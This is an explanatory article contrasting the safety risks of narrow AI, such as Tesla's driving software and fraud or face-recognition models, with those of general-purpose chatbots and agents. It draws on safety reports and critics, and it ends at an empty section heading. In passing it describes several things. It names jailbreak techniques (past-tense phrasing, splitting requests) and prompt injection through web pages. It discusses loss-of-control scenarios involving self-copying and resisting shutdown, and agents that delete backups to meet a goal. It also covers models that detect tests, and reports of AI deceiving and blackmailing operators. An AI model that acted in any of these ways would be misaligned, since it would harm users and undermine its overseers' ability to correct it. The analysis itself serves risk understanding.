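# How the AI in Teslas and other everyday products differs in risk from chatbots

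## How the AI in cars and consumer products works, and how chatbots work

Most of the AI in everyday products does one job. The software that steers a Tesla, for example, cannot write a letter or unlock a phone by recognizing its owner's face. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini respond to almost any request in ordinary language, and many can now also operate other software. They reached the general public after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Researchers, companies and regulators disagree about how much this difference in breadth matters for safety. The two kinds of system work more similarly than their uses suggest, and much of the disagreement is about exactly how they differ.

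### Narrow and general-purpose AI

The most widely used definitions come from the *International AI Safety Report*, a research review that grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The first edition (January 2025) describes narrow AI as AI specialised for one task or a few very similar ones, such as ranking search results or playing chess. In the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define general-purpose AI as models and systems "capable of performing a wide variety of tasks across different contexts".

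Under this definition, an AI system is general-purpose if it can be used for a range of tasks, whether or not it can hold a conversation. Bengio and colleagues include image generators and robot-control models. They also include AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of molecules, because researchers can adapt it to several tasks in biology.

A Tesla's driving software is narrow by this test, since all it does for the customer is drive. The engineering behind it is less narrow. In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy (2026), Tesla's head of AI, presented the driving network as one of a family, with much of the work behind it carrying over to a humanoid robot called Optimus and to a program that operates a computer by looking at the screen and moving the mouse.

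### How a Tesla steers itself

Tesla's main driver-assistance product is FSD (Supervised), short for Full Self-Driving. It steers, accelerates and brakes on highways and city streets while a human driver watches the road. Autopilot is an older product with fewer features.

In one of Elluswamy's examples of a driving decision, a Tesla came to a giant puddle. The oncoming lane was empty and the view ahead was clear, so the car could drive through the water or briefly enter the oncoming lane to avoid it. A strict rule against entering that lane would have sent the car through the puddle, but the Tesla went around it.

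A Tesla's driving decisions start with images from eight cameras that cover the full circle around the car, according to Tesla's *Article 39*, an online dashboard with evidence for European regulators and the company's own collision statistics. An onboard computer processes the images, with help from satellite positioning and motion sensors. Tesla does not use radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses.

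All of this goes into one neural network, which is made up of a very large number of simple arithmetic units arranged in layers. The connections between units have adjustable strengths, called weights, and each layer transforms the numbers it receives from the layer before. Bengio and colleagues explain that in image networks generally, early layers respond to edges and basic shapes, and deeper layers combine these into patterns that correspond to whole objects. So the grey patch, the lane markings and the empty stretch of road all affect the numbers in the deeper layers, even though no engineer has written a definition of a puddle.

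The network's output is tiny compared with its input. It produces a trajectory, meaning a path and a speed along it. Tesla describes this step as a continuous probabilistic optimisation, and contrasts it with the fixed rules that existing European regulations were written for. Elluswamy says the final output is two values, the next steering command and the next acceleration, with braking as negative acceleration. He gave the example of seven five-megapixel cameras and thirty seconds of history, which would produce roughly two billion input tokens, or units of data, for every two output tokens. A leading language model takes in a million or two. The wheel turns slightly, the cameras deliver new frames, and the calculation runs again. Two chips each run a copy of the network and cross-check each other, so one can keep driving if the other fails.

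The weights come from training, mostly on human driving. In the simplest version, a computer feeds the network a recorded scene, compares its output with what the human driver did at that moment, and adjusts every weight slightly to narrow the gap. Repeating this over enough scenes produces a network that Tesla says has learned to "imitate high quality and safe driving from humans". Tesla's design is end-to-end, meaning the correction runs from the controls all the way back to the camera inputs. Elluswamy made that point in an October 2025 post, which Teslarati covered in *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*. He wrote that customers' cars each day supply data equivalent to 500 years of driving, from which Tesla's software picks out the rare and instructive moments.

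A well-known weakness of imitation is that a small error puts the car somewhere a good driver would not have been, and the recordings hold few examples of how to recover from there. Simulation helps with this. Tesla has trained another network that takes the current scene and an action and generates what the eight cameras would record next. Engineers can join the two networks in a loop, so that each action the driving software chooses changes the video it receives next. Elluswamy described a case in which a Tesla passed too close to someone walking a dog at night and the driver took over. Engineers replayed the clip with newer software and confirmed that it gave the pedestrian more room.

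For about two decades, developers built driving software in modules, with one to detect objects, another to predict their movements and a third to plan a route between them. Elluswamy says most of Tesla's rivals still do, and with more kinds of sensor. He concedes that a modular system is easier to debug, because engineers can inspect what each module passes to the next. The argument for end-to-end systems is that useful information gets lost between modules, and that nobody can write rules for some judgments, such as whether a straggling chicken means to cross the road (Elluswamy's example).

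The drawback is that nobody can find the reason for an action by reading the code. Tesla partly makes up for this by having the network produce extra outputs, such as the positions of other vehicles or a description of the scene in words. Engineers use these to trace mistakes, but they fall well short of guaranteeing safety. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, concludes that no one can expect formal proofs of safety for systems this complex. It adds that further training changes the network's weights, which invalidates any earlier checks. Engineers therefore have to rely on testing, on the road and in simulation. Chatbot developers also lack formal proofs of safety and have to rely on testing.

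### Who is responsible for the driving

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. FSD (Supervised) is a Level 2 system. It controls steering and speed, while the driver must watch the road, notice whatever the system misses and take over when necessary. A camera in the cabin and a sensor in the steering wheel check that the driver is paying attention. If the driver isn't, the car gives increasingly strong warnings and finally slows to a stop.

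A Level 4 system drives without human supervision within its operating domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions it was designed for. If something goes wrong, it must bring the car to safety by itself. Waymo, a sister company of Google, and Tesla both run robotaxis at this level. By June 2026 Tesla had cars without a safety driver in Austin, Houston and Dallas, and in December 2026 it enlarged its operating domain by extending the Austin service to the suburbs of Round Rock and Cedar Park.

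As Tesla points out, the SAE standard assigns a level according to "the design intention for the feature", which in practice means who is responsible for the driving, not how capable the system is. A Model Y is a Level 2 car when its owner drives it to work with FSD (Supervised) on, while a Model Y carrying a paying passenger with nobody at the wheel is working at Level 4. A Level 2 system can therefore be very capable. It can also be used in conditions its developers never prepared it for, because the driver is there to take over. For example, Elluswamy said that Tesla first released the software in China without training it on any Chinese data.

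### Four other single-purpose systems

A social media app starts with a large pool of posts it could show and a record of what the user has watched, liked and skipped. A model estimates how likely the user is to watch, click on or reply to each post, and the app sorts the posts by score. The estimates are often good, but they predict what people will respond to, which includes plenty of posts they would rather not have seen.

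Face recognition software turns a photographed face into a list of numbers, so that two pictures of the same person give similar lists. It compares the new list with stored ones and reports a match if they are close enough. It can match the wrong person or miss the right one, and searching through millions of faces gives far more chances of a wrong match than unlocking a phone does.

A bank's fraud model estimates the probability that a card payment is fraudulent from its amount, place and time, and from the customer's past spending. Its most common error is the false alarm, because fraud is rare. If 100 in 100,000 payments are fraudulent, and the model catches 90 of them but also flags 1 per cent of the honest ones, it will stop about 1,000 honest payments.

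A smartwatch shines light into the wrist and works out the pulse from the reflection. A model checks the gaps between beats for a pattern that suggests atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder that raises the risk of stroke. If it finds one, the watch shows a message advising the wearer to see a doctor. The watch can miss episodes that occur between readings, and it can alarm healthy people, especially young ones, among whom the disorder is uncommon.

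In each case, engineers decide the form of the output before anyone uses the product. A fraud model, for example, always returns a probability, though that probability may be wrong.

### How a chatbot is made

A chatbot can return any text. It is built around a large language model, a neural network that developers train first to predict text and then to answer people.

Building a chatbot starts with a huge collection of text from the internet. Developers clean it, remove duplicates and filter out harmful material. Software then splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the model is given a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. After "the driver braked because the light turned", most of the probability should go to "red", with a little left for "yellow". Training then compares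 these probabilities with the actual next token. If the model gave that token a probability of p, its error is −log p, which is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. The computer adjusts the model's weights to reduce the error and moves on to the next example.

This is similar to how a Tesla learns. The car's network learns to predict what a driver did next, while the chatbot's learns to predict what a writer wrote next. In both cases, millions of small corrections replace work that programmers once did by hand. Unlike driving data, text covers nearly everything people write about, so a model that predicts it well has to learn grammar, facts, computer code and many styles of argument. Bengio and colleagues report that pre-training a leading model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Most such models use a design called the transformer,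 whose "attention" mechanism gives more weight to the parts of the input that matter most for the prediction.

Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, because lists of questions are common online. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers in a particular field or style. They also have people compare or rate its answers, then adjust the model to make preferred answers more likely, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. For mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result, developers can reward correct answers directly. Human ratings are less reliable than these checks because people can prefer an answer that is wrong.

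The characteristic error of chatbots, which results from this process, is a fluent, confident statement that is false. Researchers call this a hallucination. Bengio and colleagues give a harmless example, in which a riddle asks for something dark that lives up high until it is ground and stays dry until it is drowned. One system answered "a sugar cube" and explained line by line why that fitted. A reasoning system, which developers train to write out intermediate steps before it answers, went through a pencil, coffee beans and a candle and settled on coffee. The extra steps use more computing power and have greatly improved results on hard problems, though they can also become irrelevant or repetitive.

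Before release, developers build the model into a product. The same report gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and connections to other applications. Many such systems include filters, separate software that checks requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Chatbots have no close equivalent of an operating domain. A company can train its chatbot to decline certain requests, but users can type anything, and developers don't list the conditions their testing covered.

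### From chatbot to agent

A chatbot asked to plan a trip returns an itinerary, which the user can follow, correct or ignore. An AI agent can book the trip. Both may use the same model, but developers have given the agent tools, such as a web browser, a memory and a command line. They connect the model to these tools with software that engineers call scaffolding.

The model still produces text, but the scaffolding treats some of that text as commands. The agent opens an airline's website, reads the page, selects a flight, fills in the passenger's details, checks the confirmation and goes on to the hotel. At every step, the result of the last action becomes part of the next input. A self-driving car runs the same kind of loop many times a second, and both can do harm without anyone acting on their advice. But the car can only steer and change speed, while an agent can do whatever its tools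 and its user's accounts allow, which on an ordinary computer includes sending messages, spending money, deleting files and running new programs.

A person who reads a chatbot's answer before using it has a chance to catch mistakes, but an agent acts without that check unless someone adds one, for instance by requiring approval before each purchase. Bengio and colleagues conclude that agents carry heightened risks because people find it harder to step in before a failure does damage.

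### How many people use each kind

Social media feeds reach the most people. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, counted about 3.5 billion daily users across its apps in September 2025. Face unlocking, fraud scoring and heart alerts come with phones, bank cards and watches, so people rarely choose them and companies rarely publish how many people use them.

Tesla's numbers are much smaller but growing fast. In its results for the second quarter of 2026, Tesla listed 1.48 million active FSD subscriptions, up from 0.95 million a year earlier, and by October the figure was 1.74 million. Lambert (2026) points out in *Tesla FSD ‘subscriptions’ hit 1.74M, counted the way Musk’s pay package wants* that the total includes people who bought the feature outright. The total is also a poor measure of how often people turn the system on, and mileage is more informative. Tesla owners in North America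 drove about 1.9 billion miles with FSD (Supervised) on the company's newer hardware in 2025, about 63 per cent of them on highways. Tesla's tables show about 13 miles of manual driving for each of those FSD miles. In June 2026 Elluswamy put the total distance driven with FSD since launch at over 10 billion miles.

The Tencent News article *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”* (苏, 2026) reports that Tesla's robotaxis had travelled nearly 3.2 million kilometres, or 2 million miles, with no human driver by the end of September 2026. That month Tesla put its Cybercab into service, a two-seater without pedals or a steering wheel that also carries the chatbot Grok. On 2 December the company announced 10 million "autonomous" miles. *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* (Kothari) notes that Tesla did not make clear whether this included supervised trips or testing. It may not have,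 since the driverless total grew about eightfold over the third quarter and would reach between 8 and 9 million miles after nine more weeks at that pace. Either way, Waymo is far ahead, with over 200 million miles. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla drove more miles than Waymo in Austin for one week in October, but that Waymo was still driving seven times as many miles a week across the country.

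Chatbots have spread faster than either. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence up to late 2025, put weekly users of the leading general-purpose systems at 700 million or more. In September 2026, OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users for its own products alone in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. In some countries more than half the population uses AI of this kind, but Bengio and colleagues thought the share was probably still below a tenth across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

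## The case that chatbots bring new kinds of danger

Engineers usually begin safety work by listing what could go wrong. For a car's driving software, the list is long but finite, because the software can only steer and change speed. Nobody can write an equivalent list for a chatbot, because it does many kinds of jobs and each can go wrong in its own way. In one afternoon it might draft a will, explain a blood test and debug a water company's software.

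No developer can foresee every situation a car will meet, but any harm the driving software does has to come from how the car moves. With a chatbot, no one sets a limit in advance on either the situations or the types of harm. Bengio and colleagues conclude in the 2026 safety report that testing before release cannot reveal every way a general-purpose system will fail.

### The argument from generality

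Anyone can change what a chatbot does by typing. People do talk chatbots into things their developers trained them to decline, whereas a passenger can't talk a robotaxi into running a red light. Bengio and colleagues report that chatbots have become harder to manipulate this way, but putting a request in the past tense or splitting it into harmless-looking pieces still sometimes works. Attackers can also use prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page that an agent may follow when it reads the page.

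Developers also release models without fully knowing what they can do. A network trained on most of the internet might turn out to have learned virology, unlike one trained to drive. OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, outperformed 94 per cent of experts at finding faults in virology lab procedures. That year several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out, after testing, that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. How much such help matters in practice is uncertain, since the novice would still need equipment, materials and some laboratory skill.

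Standard tests can miss large changes in behaviour. In one study that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed about the same. Some models can also distinguish tests from real use, which makes good test results harder to trust.

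A chatbot with access to tools can act on its wrong answers, often before anyone can notice the error. When several agents work together, one can build on another's mistake.

Finally, a small number of models, mostly from the United States and China, now underlie many applications in healthcare, finance and education. A flaw in one model can affect every application that uses it at once, and fixing the flaw can disrupt those services. Using several suppliers may help less than buyers hope, because separately developed models seem to process information in similar ways and may share weaknesses.

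### Three categories of risk

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, which is deliberate harm; malfunctions, in which a system fails to work as its developer or user intended; and systemic risks, which come from widespread use and can arise even when every system works properly. Their report doesn't cover driving software, but its risks fit the same categories.

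| Category | Driving software | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | An attacker breaks into the software and takes over the steering | A fraudster uses it to write scam messages |
| Malfunctions | The car fails to brake for a pedestrian | It invents a legal precedent, which a lawyer cites in court |
| Systemic risks | Taxi and lorry drivers lose work | Employers hire fewer junior writers, and users stop checking its answers |

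The car has an entry in every row, so the categories alone don't show that chatbots bring a new kind of danger. The difference is that each row covers a wider range of harms for chatbots. An attacker has to hack a car to take over its steering, whereas the fraudster only has to ask the chatbot for help. The chatbot's row for malicious use also includes cyberattacks, blackmail, fake intimate images and help with weapons. Chatbots can also malfunction in any field where people rely on them. In one medical study that Bengio and colleagues cite, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19 per cent of the questions.

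Bengio and colleagues' report describes one malfunction that has no real counterpart in a car: "loss of control", in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is impossible or extremely difficult. A car that stopped responding to its operator would be dangerous until its battery ran down, but it could not copy itself to another computer or persuade someone to leave it running. To escape control in this sense, an AI system would need the ability to undermine oversight, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gave it the opportunity.

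Bengio and colleagues judged, on evidence from before December 2025, that AI systems lacked the necessary abilities. They noted that the length of the software tasks that agents could complete was doubling about every seven months. Agents have improved a great deal since then. Some experts think human extinction is plausible, while others expect that AI will never acquire the abilities or that monitoring will catch the problem first.

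The categories were never meant to rank all AI by danger. Bengio and colleagues dropped bias and privacy, two of the main complaints about face recognition, from the 2026 edition to concentrate on risks from the most capable models.

### Why Bengio and Russell worry about agents

Yoshua Bengio, the Montreal computer scientist who chairs the safety report, has a more specific concern than generality. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) think the greatest danger comes from combining intelligence with agency, the ability to change the world in pursuit of goals.

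Bengio and his co-authors start with the difficulty of stating a goal. Suppose a company tells an agent to cut its data storage bill, and the agent deletes the backups. The agent has followed its instructions, because nobody thought to mention the backups. Bengio and his co-authors compare this to people who obey the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. A more capable agent will find more such loopholes. Even if the goal is stated well, the system may learn a slightly different one that produces the same behaviour throughout training and testing, and different behaviour only afterwards.

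Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to keep itself running. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee. Nobody gave the robot a wish to survive, but it can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off, so it has a reason to prevent that. Bengio and his co-authors make the same argument about acquiring money and computing power, which help with most goals. They cite Russell and others who compare building superhuman agents, before anyone knows how to control them, to creating a new and more intelligent species.

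Learning from human examples may add to the problem. A language model learns from text by people who lie, hold grudges and want to stay alive, and Bengio and his co-authors worry about what a superhuman agent would do with even ordinary human failings. A Tesla's network also learns from people, though only from how they drive. It could learn to roll through stop signs, but it has no examples of blackmail to learn from.

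The paper lists several ways to make agents safer, and making them less general is only one of them. Developers can narrow what a system knows, limit the actions open to it, shorten the period over which it can plan, or have another AI check its actions. A car's driving software already has the first three limits. Bengio and his co-authors prefer to keep a system's broad knowledge but remove its goals. They propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and estimate how likely statements are to be true, without trying to bring anything about. If that worked, the system would be very general but carry much less of the danger they fear. Someone could still ask it how to do something terrible, so they also propose screening its answers.

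Bengio has since described the dangers more broadly. His *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (2025) lists destruction by weak actors, concentration of power among strong ones and loss of control to rogue AI. He told Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that several of his concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", and that there was now some evidence for them, including early signs of deception. In Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless': Godfather Of AI* (2026), he points out that AI can be extremely good at some things and weak at others, so it could be dangerous without being good at everything. He says it may already have dangerous abilities.

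### Marcus's case for specialised systems

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of large language models, also prefers narrow systems, but for a different reason. He made his argument in a 2025 New York Times essay, an extract of which has circulated under the heading *Stop Deploying General-Purpose AI Models For Everything*. He writes that the industry cannot guarantee that generative AI will follow its safety instructions, and that studies have recorded it deceiving its operators and attempting blackmail. He says specialised systems such as Waymo's driving software and AlphaFold won't do this because "their operating parameters are much narrower".

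For driving software this is hard to dispute, because blackmail requires a message and software that controls a steering wheel and brakes can't send one. AlphaFold is harder to classify. LeCun (2026), another pioneer of neural networks, agrees with Marcus that the best protein models are specialised, but the safety report counts AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose. Under either label, AlphaFold 3 can't blackmail anyone, because it outputs molecular structures rather than messages.

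An AI built for a narrow task can still deceive people if the task involves talking to them. Bengio and colleagues mention a game-playing AI that failed to reply to another player and then claimed it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. This was Cicero, which Meta built to play a single board game, Diplomacy, in which players negotiate in ordinary language. Despite its narrow purpose, Cicero produced a lie because it could generate sentences and had a game to win.

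Marcus does not regard narrow systems as safe in general. In his 2023 essay *Face it, self-driving cars still haven't earned their stripes*, he argued that driverless cars still could not cope with the endless supply of unusual situations, and he expected the same trouble in automated doctors and all-purpose assistants. In the *Communications of the ACM* version, he complained that a passenger's safety depended too much on "the vagaries of data" and said this should remind readers of language models. Waymo has driven most of its 200 million driverless miles since then, which weakens the case for his pessimism about cars. His two essays are still compatible, because a car may fail for the same reason as a chatbot and still have far fewer ways to fail.

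Marcus (2026) also accepts that AI is already doing harm and carries many real risks, but in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* he dismisses the most extreme version of the case, predictions of human extinction by 2030, as fantasy. His preference for specialised systems doesn't depend on such predictions.

### A face matcher and a chatbot in a police station

The most detailed comparison of narrow and general-purpose AI comes from policing, where both are in use. Face recognition software is an example of narrow AI, and a chatbot that summarises witness statements is an example of general-purpose AI. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) argue that police forces want any AI to be accurate, unbiased, explainable and accountable, and that these qualities become harder to assure when forces move to general-purpose models.

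A police force can measure the accuracy of a face matcher. Suppose it tests the software on 100,000 pairs of photographs, each showing two different people, and the software wrongly reports a match for 100 of them, a false match rate of 0.1 per cent. If that is too high, the force can require a closer resemblance before the software reports a match. Suppose instead that a chatbot summarises a ten-page statement about a burglary and leaves out a passing remark that the witness's partner has taken her phone. Every sentence in the summary is true, but an officer reading it for signs of domestic abuse would miss this one. Relins and Birks say there is no settled standard for marking such a summary right or wrong. They also cite work showing that even in programming, where automatic tests exist, code that passed the tests was often unfit for use.

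Counting the matcher's errors also reveals bias. If 60 of the 100 false matches came from an ethnic group that made up 20,000 of the pairs, that group's error rate would be 0.3 per cent, against 0.05 per cent for everyone else. Bias in a summary might lie in a choice of adjective. Relins and Birks give the example of a model that calls one group's behaviour "aggressive" where it would call another's "distressed". Finding such a pattern means reading a great deal of prose closely, and the next version of the model may have a different one.

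Engineers can investigate a doubtful match by altering parts of the photograph and seeing what changes the score. This gives at most a partial explanation, but it tests the calculation that produced the match. A chatbot will give reasons for anything it writes, and they usually sound sensible. But Relins and Birks point to experiments in which such reasons left out the factors that had determined the answer. An officer who reads these reasons may become more confident without learning any more about why the model wrote what it did.

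Accountability depends on someone being able to check the output and take responsibility for it. An officer with a facial recognition match score can look at the two faces, consider where the suspect was that night and decide whether to act. But checking a summary properly requires reading the original statement, so the summary saves no time. Relins and Birks conclude that a police force cannot have both meaningful human review and all of the promised savings. They add that fluent prose is hard to doubt, citing experiments with nearly 77,000 people in which changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

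All four contrasts rest on an argument about how much work each kind of system requires. To build a face matcher, a developer has to define the task, gather examples and count errors, which covers some of the safety work. Putting a chatbot to a new use takes only a new prompt, so people can skip that work. Relins and Birks want police forces to prefer narrow tools where they are available and to pause operational use of general-purpose models until researchers have tested them on specific police tasks. They would apply this to any system that contains a general-purpose model, however specialised it looks.

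People who make this case concede that narrow AI has a poor record in criminal justice, including in face recognition and software that predicts reoffending. But they argue that its faults are easier to find than a chatbot's, and that its slow, expensive development gives regulators and researchers time to find them.

The comparison is uneven because the two tools do different jobs. A police force could ask a general-purpose model whether two photographs show the same person, and measure its errors exactly as it would a face matcher's. A narrow model built only to summarise witness statements would also leave things out, and there would be no agreed way to score its summaries. Accuracy is therefore hard to measure mainly because the output is open-ended. Driving is somewhere in between, since there are many acceptable ways to pass a parked van, but a crash is clearly a failure.

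Summaries can be tested too. Officers could read 500 statements, list the details that matter for protecting someone, and count how many the chatbot missed. They could also count how many their colleagues missed, a comparison that Relins and Birks don't make. But because chatbots are so general, someone would have to repeat the test more often. Each result would apply to one model and one kind of document, and officers might find many other uses for the chatbot before the test was finished.

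### Generality, autonomy and scale

Some of the case against chatbots would also apply to narrow systems. A chatbot without tools is very general, but it can do harm only through people who use what it writes. A robotaxi is narrow, but it can kill someone without a person approving its last action. The danger of acting without human approval therefore comes from autonomy. Generality adds to that danger by making the possible actions more varied and their results harder to foresee.

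A flaw that spreads through many products is mainly a problem of scale. A mistake in a Tesla software update could reach a very large number of cars. But those failures would all occur on roads, where one safety agency could look for a common cause. A flaw in a language model might appear in a hospital, a bank and a school, whose regulators would have no obvious reason to share what they find.

Russell's best-known example of AI pursuing the wrong goal is also a narrow system. In *Human Compatible* he describes social media software designed to maximise clicks. It can do this by showing people what they like, but also by gradually changing their tastes so that their clicks become easier to predict. The software doesn't need to understand politics or people to do this. It can affect society because billions of people use it.

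Even the worst kinds of misuse don't always require a general-purpose model. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers took software for making molecules less toxic and, with trivial changes, got it to make them more toxic. Another study found safeguards of any kind in only 3 per cent of 375 biological AI tools. Using such tools has normally taken expertise, but general-purpose models may reduce that need, because an agent can operate the software for someone who doesn't know how. There is little research on how much this increases the danger.

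Only the parts of the argument about foresight depend on a chatbot's generality. A developer cannot list a chatbot's hazards in advance because users decide what to use it for, and cannot test for every dangerous ability because training may produce abilities nobody was looking for. A bad fraud model at a bank can misjudge payments and make life miserable for thousands of customers, but no customer can make it write malware.

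## Two cases against dividing AI risk by how general a system is

Sorting AI by generality puts a robotaxi in one group and a chatbot in another. Missy Cummings, an engineer who studies self-driving cars, thinks this hides their similarities. She argues that both guess from past data and fail in similar ways, and that the car's mistakes are deadlier. System safety researchers object for a different reason. They say nobody can call a model safe or dangerous without knowing where and how people will use it.

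### Cummings's five lessons from self-driving cars

Cummings, a professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, joined NHTSA, the US road safety agency, as senior safety adviser in late 2021. In 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release, she described what she had learned there in the IEEE Spectrum article *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*.

She wrote that the AI in vehicles works on the same principles as ChatGPT. A language model uses statistics to guess the next word, a car uses them to guess the next steering input, and neither understands the situation. A search box completes "now is the time" with "for all good men", and a car that detects a shadow on the road may brake as if the shadow were an obstacle. She thought the main difference was the harm they can do, writing that "a language model may give you nonsense, a self-driving car can kill you".

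Tesla's current network fits Cummings's description better than most driving software did in 2023. She has since qualified the comparison, writing in *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* (2025) that self-driving cars do not contain generative AI, "at least for now". The linguist Emily Bender rejects such comparisons more broadly. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), she says the term "AI" lumps together, partly for marketing, unrelated technologies such as protein prediction, chess programs, photo matching and text generation. Many of these are more closely related than she suggests, because they are neural networks trained in much the same way. But the training method is a poor guide to how dangerous a system is, since many spam filters use it too.

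The essay's first lesson is that automation moves human error from the driver to the programmer. Supporters of driverless cars often cite an NHTSA figure that drivers cause 94 per cent of crashes. Cummings pointed out that NHTSA described the driver's error only as the last event in a chain that might also include poor lighting or bad road design. Software adds its own errors, which she blamed for a Pony.ai car hitting a sign in 2021 and a TuSimple lorry hitting a concrete barrier in 2022. She didn't show that software would cause as many crashes as drivers do, and *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a comparison of automated and human driving, summarises several studies that found lower crash rates for Waymo.

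The second lesson is that AI fails in ways that are hard to predict. Cummings's main example was phantom braking, in which a car brakes hard for no obvious reason and the vehicle behind may run into it. By May 2022 NHTSA had received 758 complaints about this in Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y. A year later the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported 1,500 complaints about braking in Teslas and 2,400 about sudden acceleration. Cummings said the cause of phantom braking was still unknown. She noted that a car can behave differently on the same stretch of road at different times of day, possibly because of the angle of the sun, much as a chatbot's answer can change when a user reorders the words of a question.

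Her third lesson was that a statistical guess is a poor substitute for judgement when information is limited. In June 2022 a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, started a left turn across traffic. Its software predicted that an oncoming Prius would turn, although it was going too fast to, and the robotaxi stopped in the middle of the junction. The Prius hit it, injuring people in both cars.

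The fourth lesson is that AI needs maintenance. In March 2023 a Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus. The car's lidar had detected the bus correctly, but a model overrode the lidar data with its own estimate of where the back of the bus would be, based on the dimensions of an ordinary bus. Cummings used the crash to warn about model drift, in which the world changes and a model's training no longer fits it. She expected language models to have the same problem, because they could not learn about anything new until enough people had written about it. Web search has since reduced that problem by letting chatbots look up recent news, but a chatbot could still fail to use correct information it has found, as the Cruise car did with its lidar data.

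Finally, Cummings warned about effects on a whole city. Self-driving cars stop in situations they cannot handle, which is sensible for one car, but 20 Cruise cars caused a huge traffic jam when they lost their connection at the same time. Cummings later described a similar case in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026). During a power cut in San Francisco the previous December, Waymo's cars stopped to wait for their remote operators and gridlocked the city.

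She wanted regulators to define where AI systems may operate and to issue permits accordingly, rather than impose a ban or even a pause. Such permitting is easier for a robotaxi than for a chatbot, which has no clear operating domain.

### What later evidence says about her argument

Cummings now describes phantom braking as a hallucination, the word researchers use for a chatbot's false statements. In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (2026), she analysed self-driving car crashes in California in 2023. In half of them, another vehicle hit the self-driving car from behind, compared with about 30 per cent of crashes involving human drivers. She attributes these crashes to cars braking for obstacles that may not have existed.

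That comparison is weaker than it looks, because it uses shares of crashes rather than rates. Being hit from behind is the kind of crash a car can do least about, so it can make up a larger share of a car's crashes if the car avoids most other kinds. Suppose that over the same distance, human drivers have 100 crashes and robotaxis have 40, and that another vehicle hits them from behind in 30 and 20 of those crashes respectively. The robotaxis' share is higher, at 50 per cent, but other vehicles hit them from behind a third less often.

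*Where ADS Crashes Differ* also cites an analysis of California test reports from 2014 to 2017. In most of those crashes, too, the automated car was hit from behind, usually while stopped or barely moving. That doesn't suggest emergency braking at speed, though a car that stops where a person would have kept going can surprise the driver behind. Phantom braking is a real fault, but we can't tell from these figures how many crashes it causes.

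It also matters that so many of her examples come from Cruise. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared crashes per million miles in San Francisco and found Waymo below the human benchmark and Cruise well above it. If two companies with broadly similar technology can differ that much, the statistical principles they share can't explain most of the danger.

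The Cruise crash that Cummings discusses in most detail happened in October 2023, after her essay. A human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and then pulled over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. The car's cameras had detected her and its accelerometers had registered the collision, but the software did not determine where she was. Cummings thinks a human driver would probably not have moved the car.

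She expected language models to handle uncertainty just as badly. Her 2025 paper relies heavily on tests of GPT-4, a 2023 model that planned a route correctly only about 10 per cent of the time in one experiment. Those scores are weak evidence about current models. She also listed mathematics among generative AI's weaknesses, but leading models now solve research-level problems. Her warning about confident error holds up better, because chatbots still sometimes make false statements fluently.

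Cummings's remark about nonsense has held up worst, and she has moved away from it. In her later papers she rates AI by how badly a failure could hurt people and how unpredictable its output is. A robot vacuum cleaner is low-risk even if it moves at random. Speech transcription for doctors is high-risk, because language models sometimes invent words. She also sees a risk of serious harm from mental-health chatbots, and cites a lawsuit over a suicide blamed on a chatbot. She ranks weapons controlled by generative AI highest, with self-driving cars just below them.

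Cummings is partly mistaken about unpredictability. She writes that neural networks give a different output every time, even for the same input, but a network with fixed weights repeats the same arithmetic, apart from small rounding differences. Chatbots vary their answers mainly because software picks each token partly at random from the network's probabilities, and developers can turn that randomness off. A much harder problem for developers, which cars and chatbots share, is that a small change in the input can produce a large change in the output.

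Her newer ratings also reintroduce generality, because a robotaxi would need only one rating, while a chatbot would need a separate one for each use, from writing birthday messages to advising on medicine doses.

### Safety as a property of the whole system

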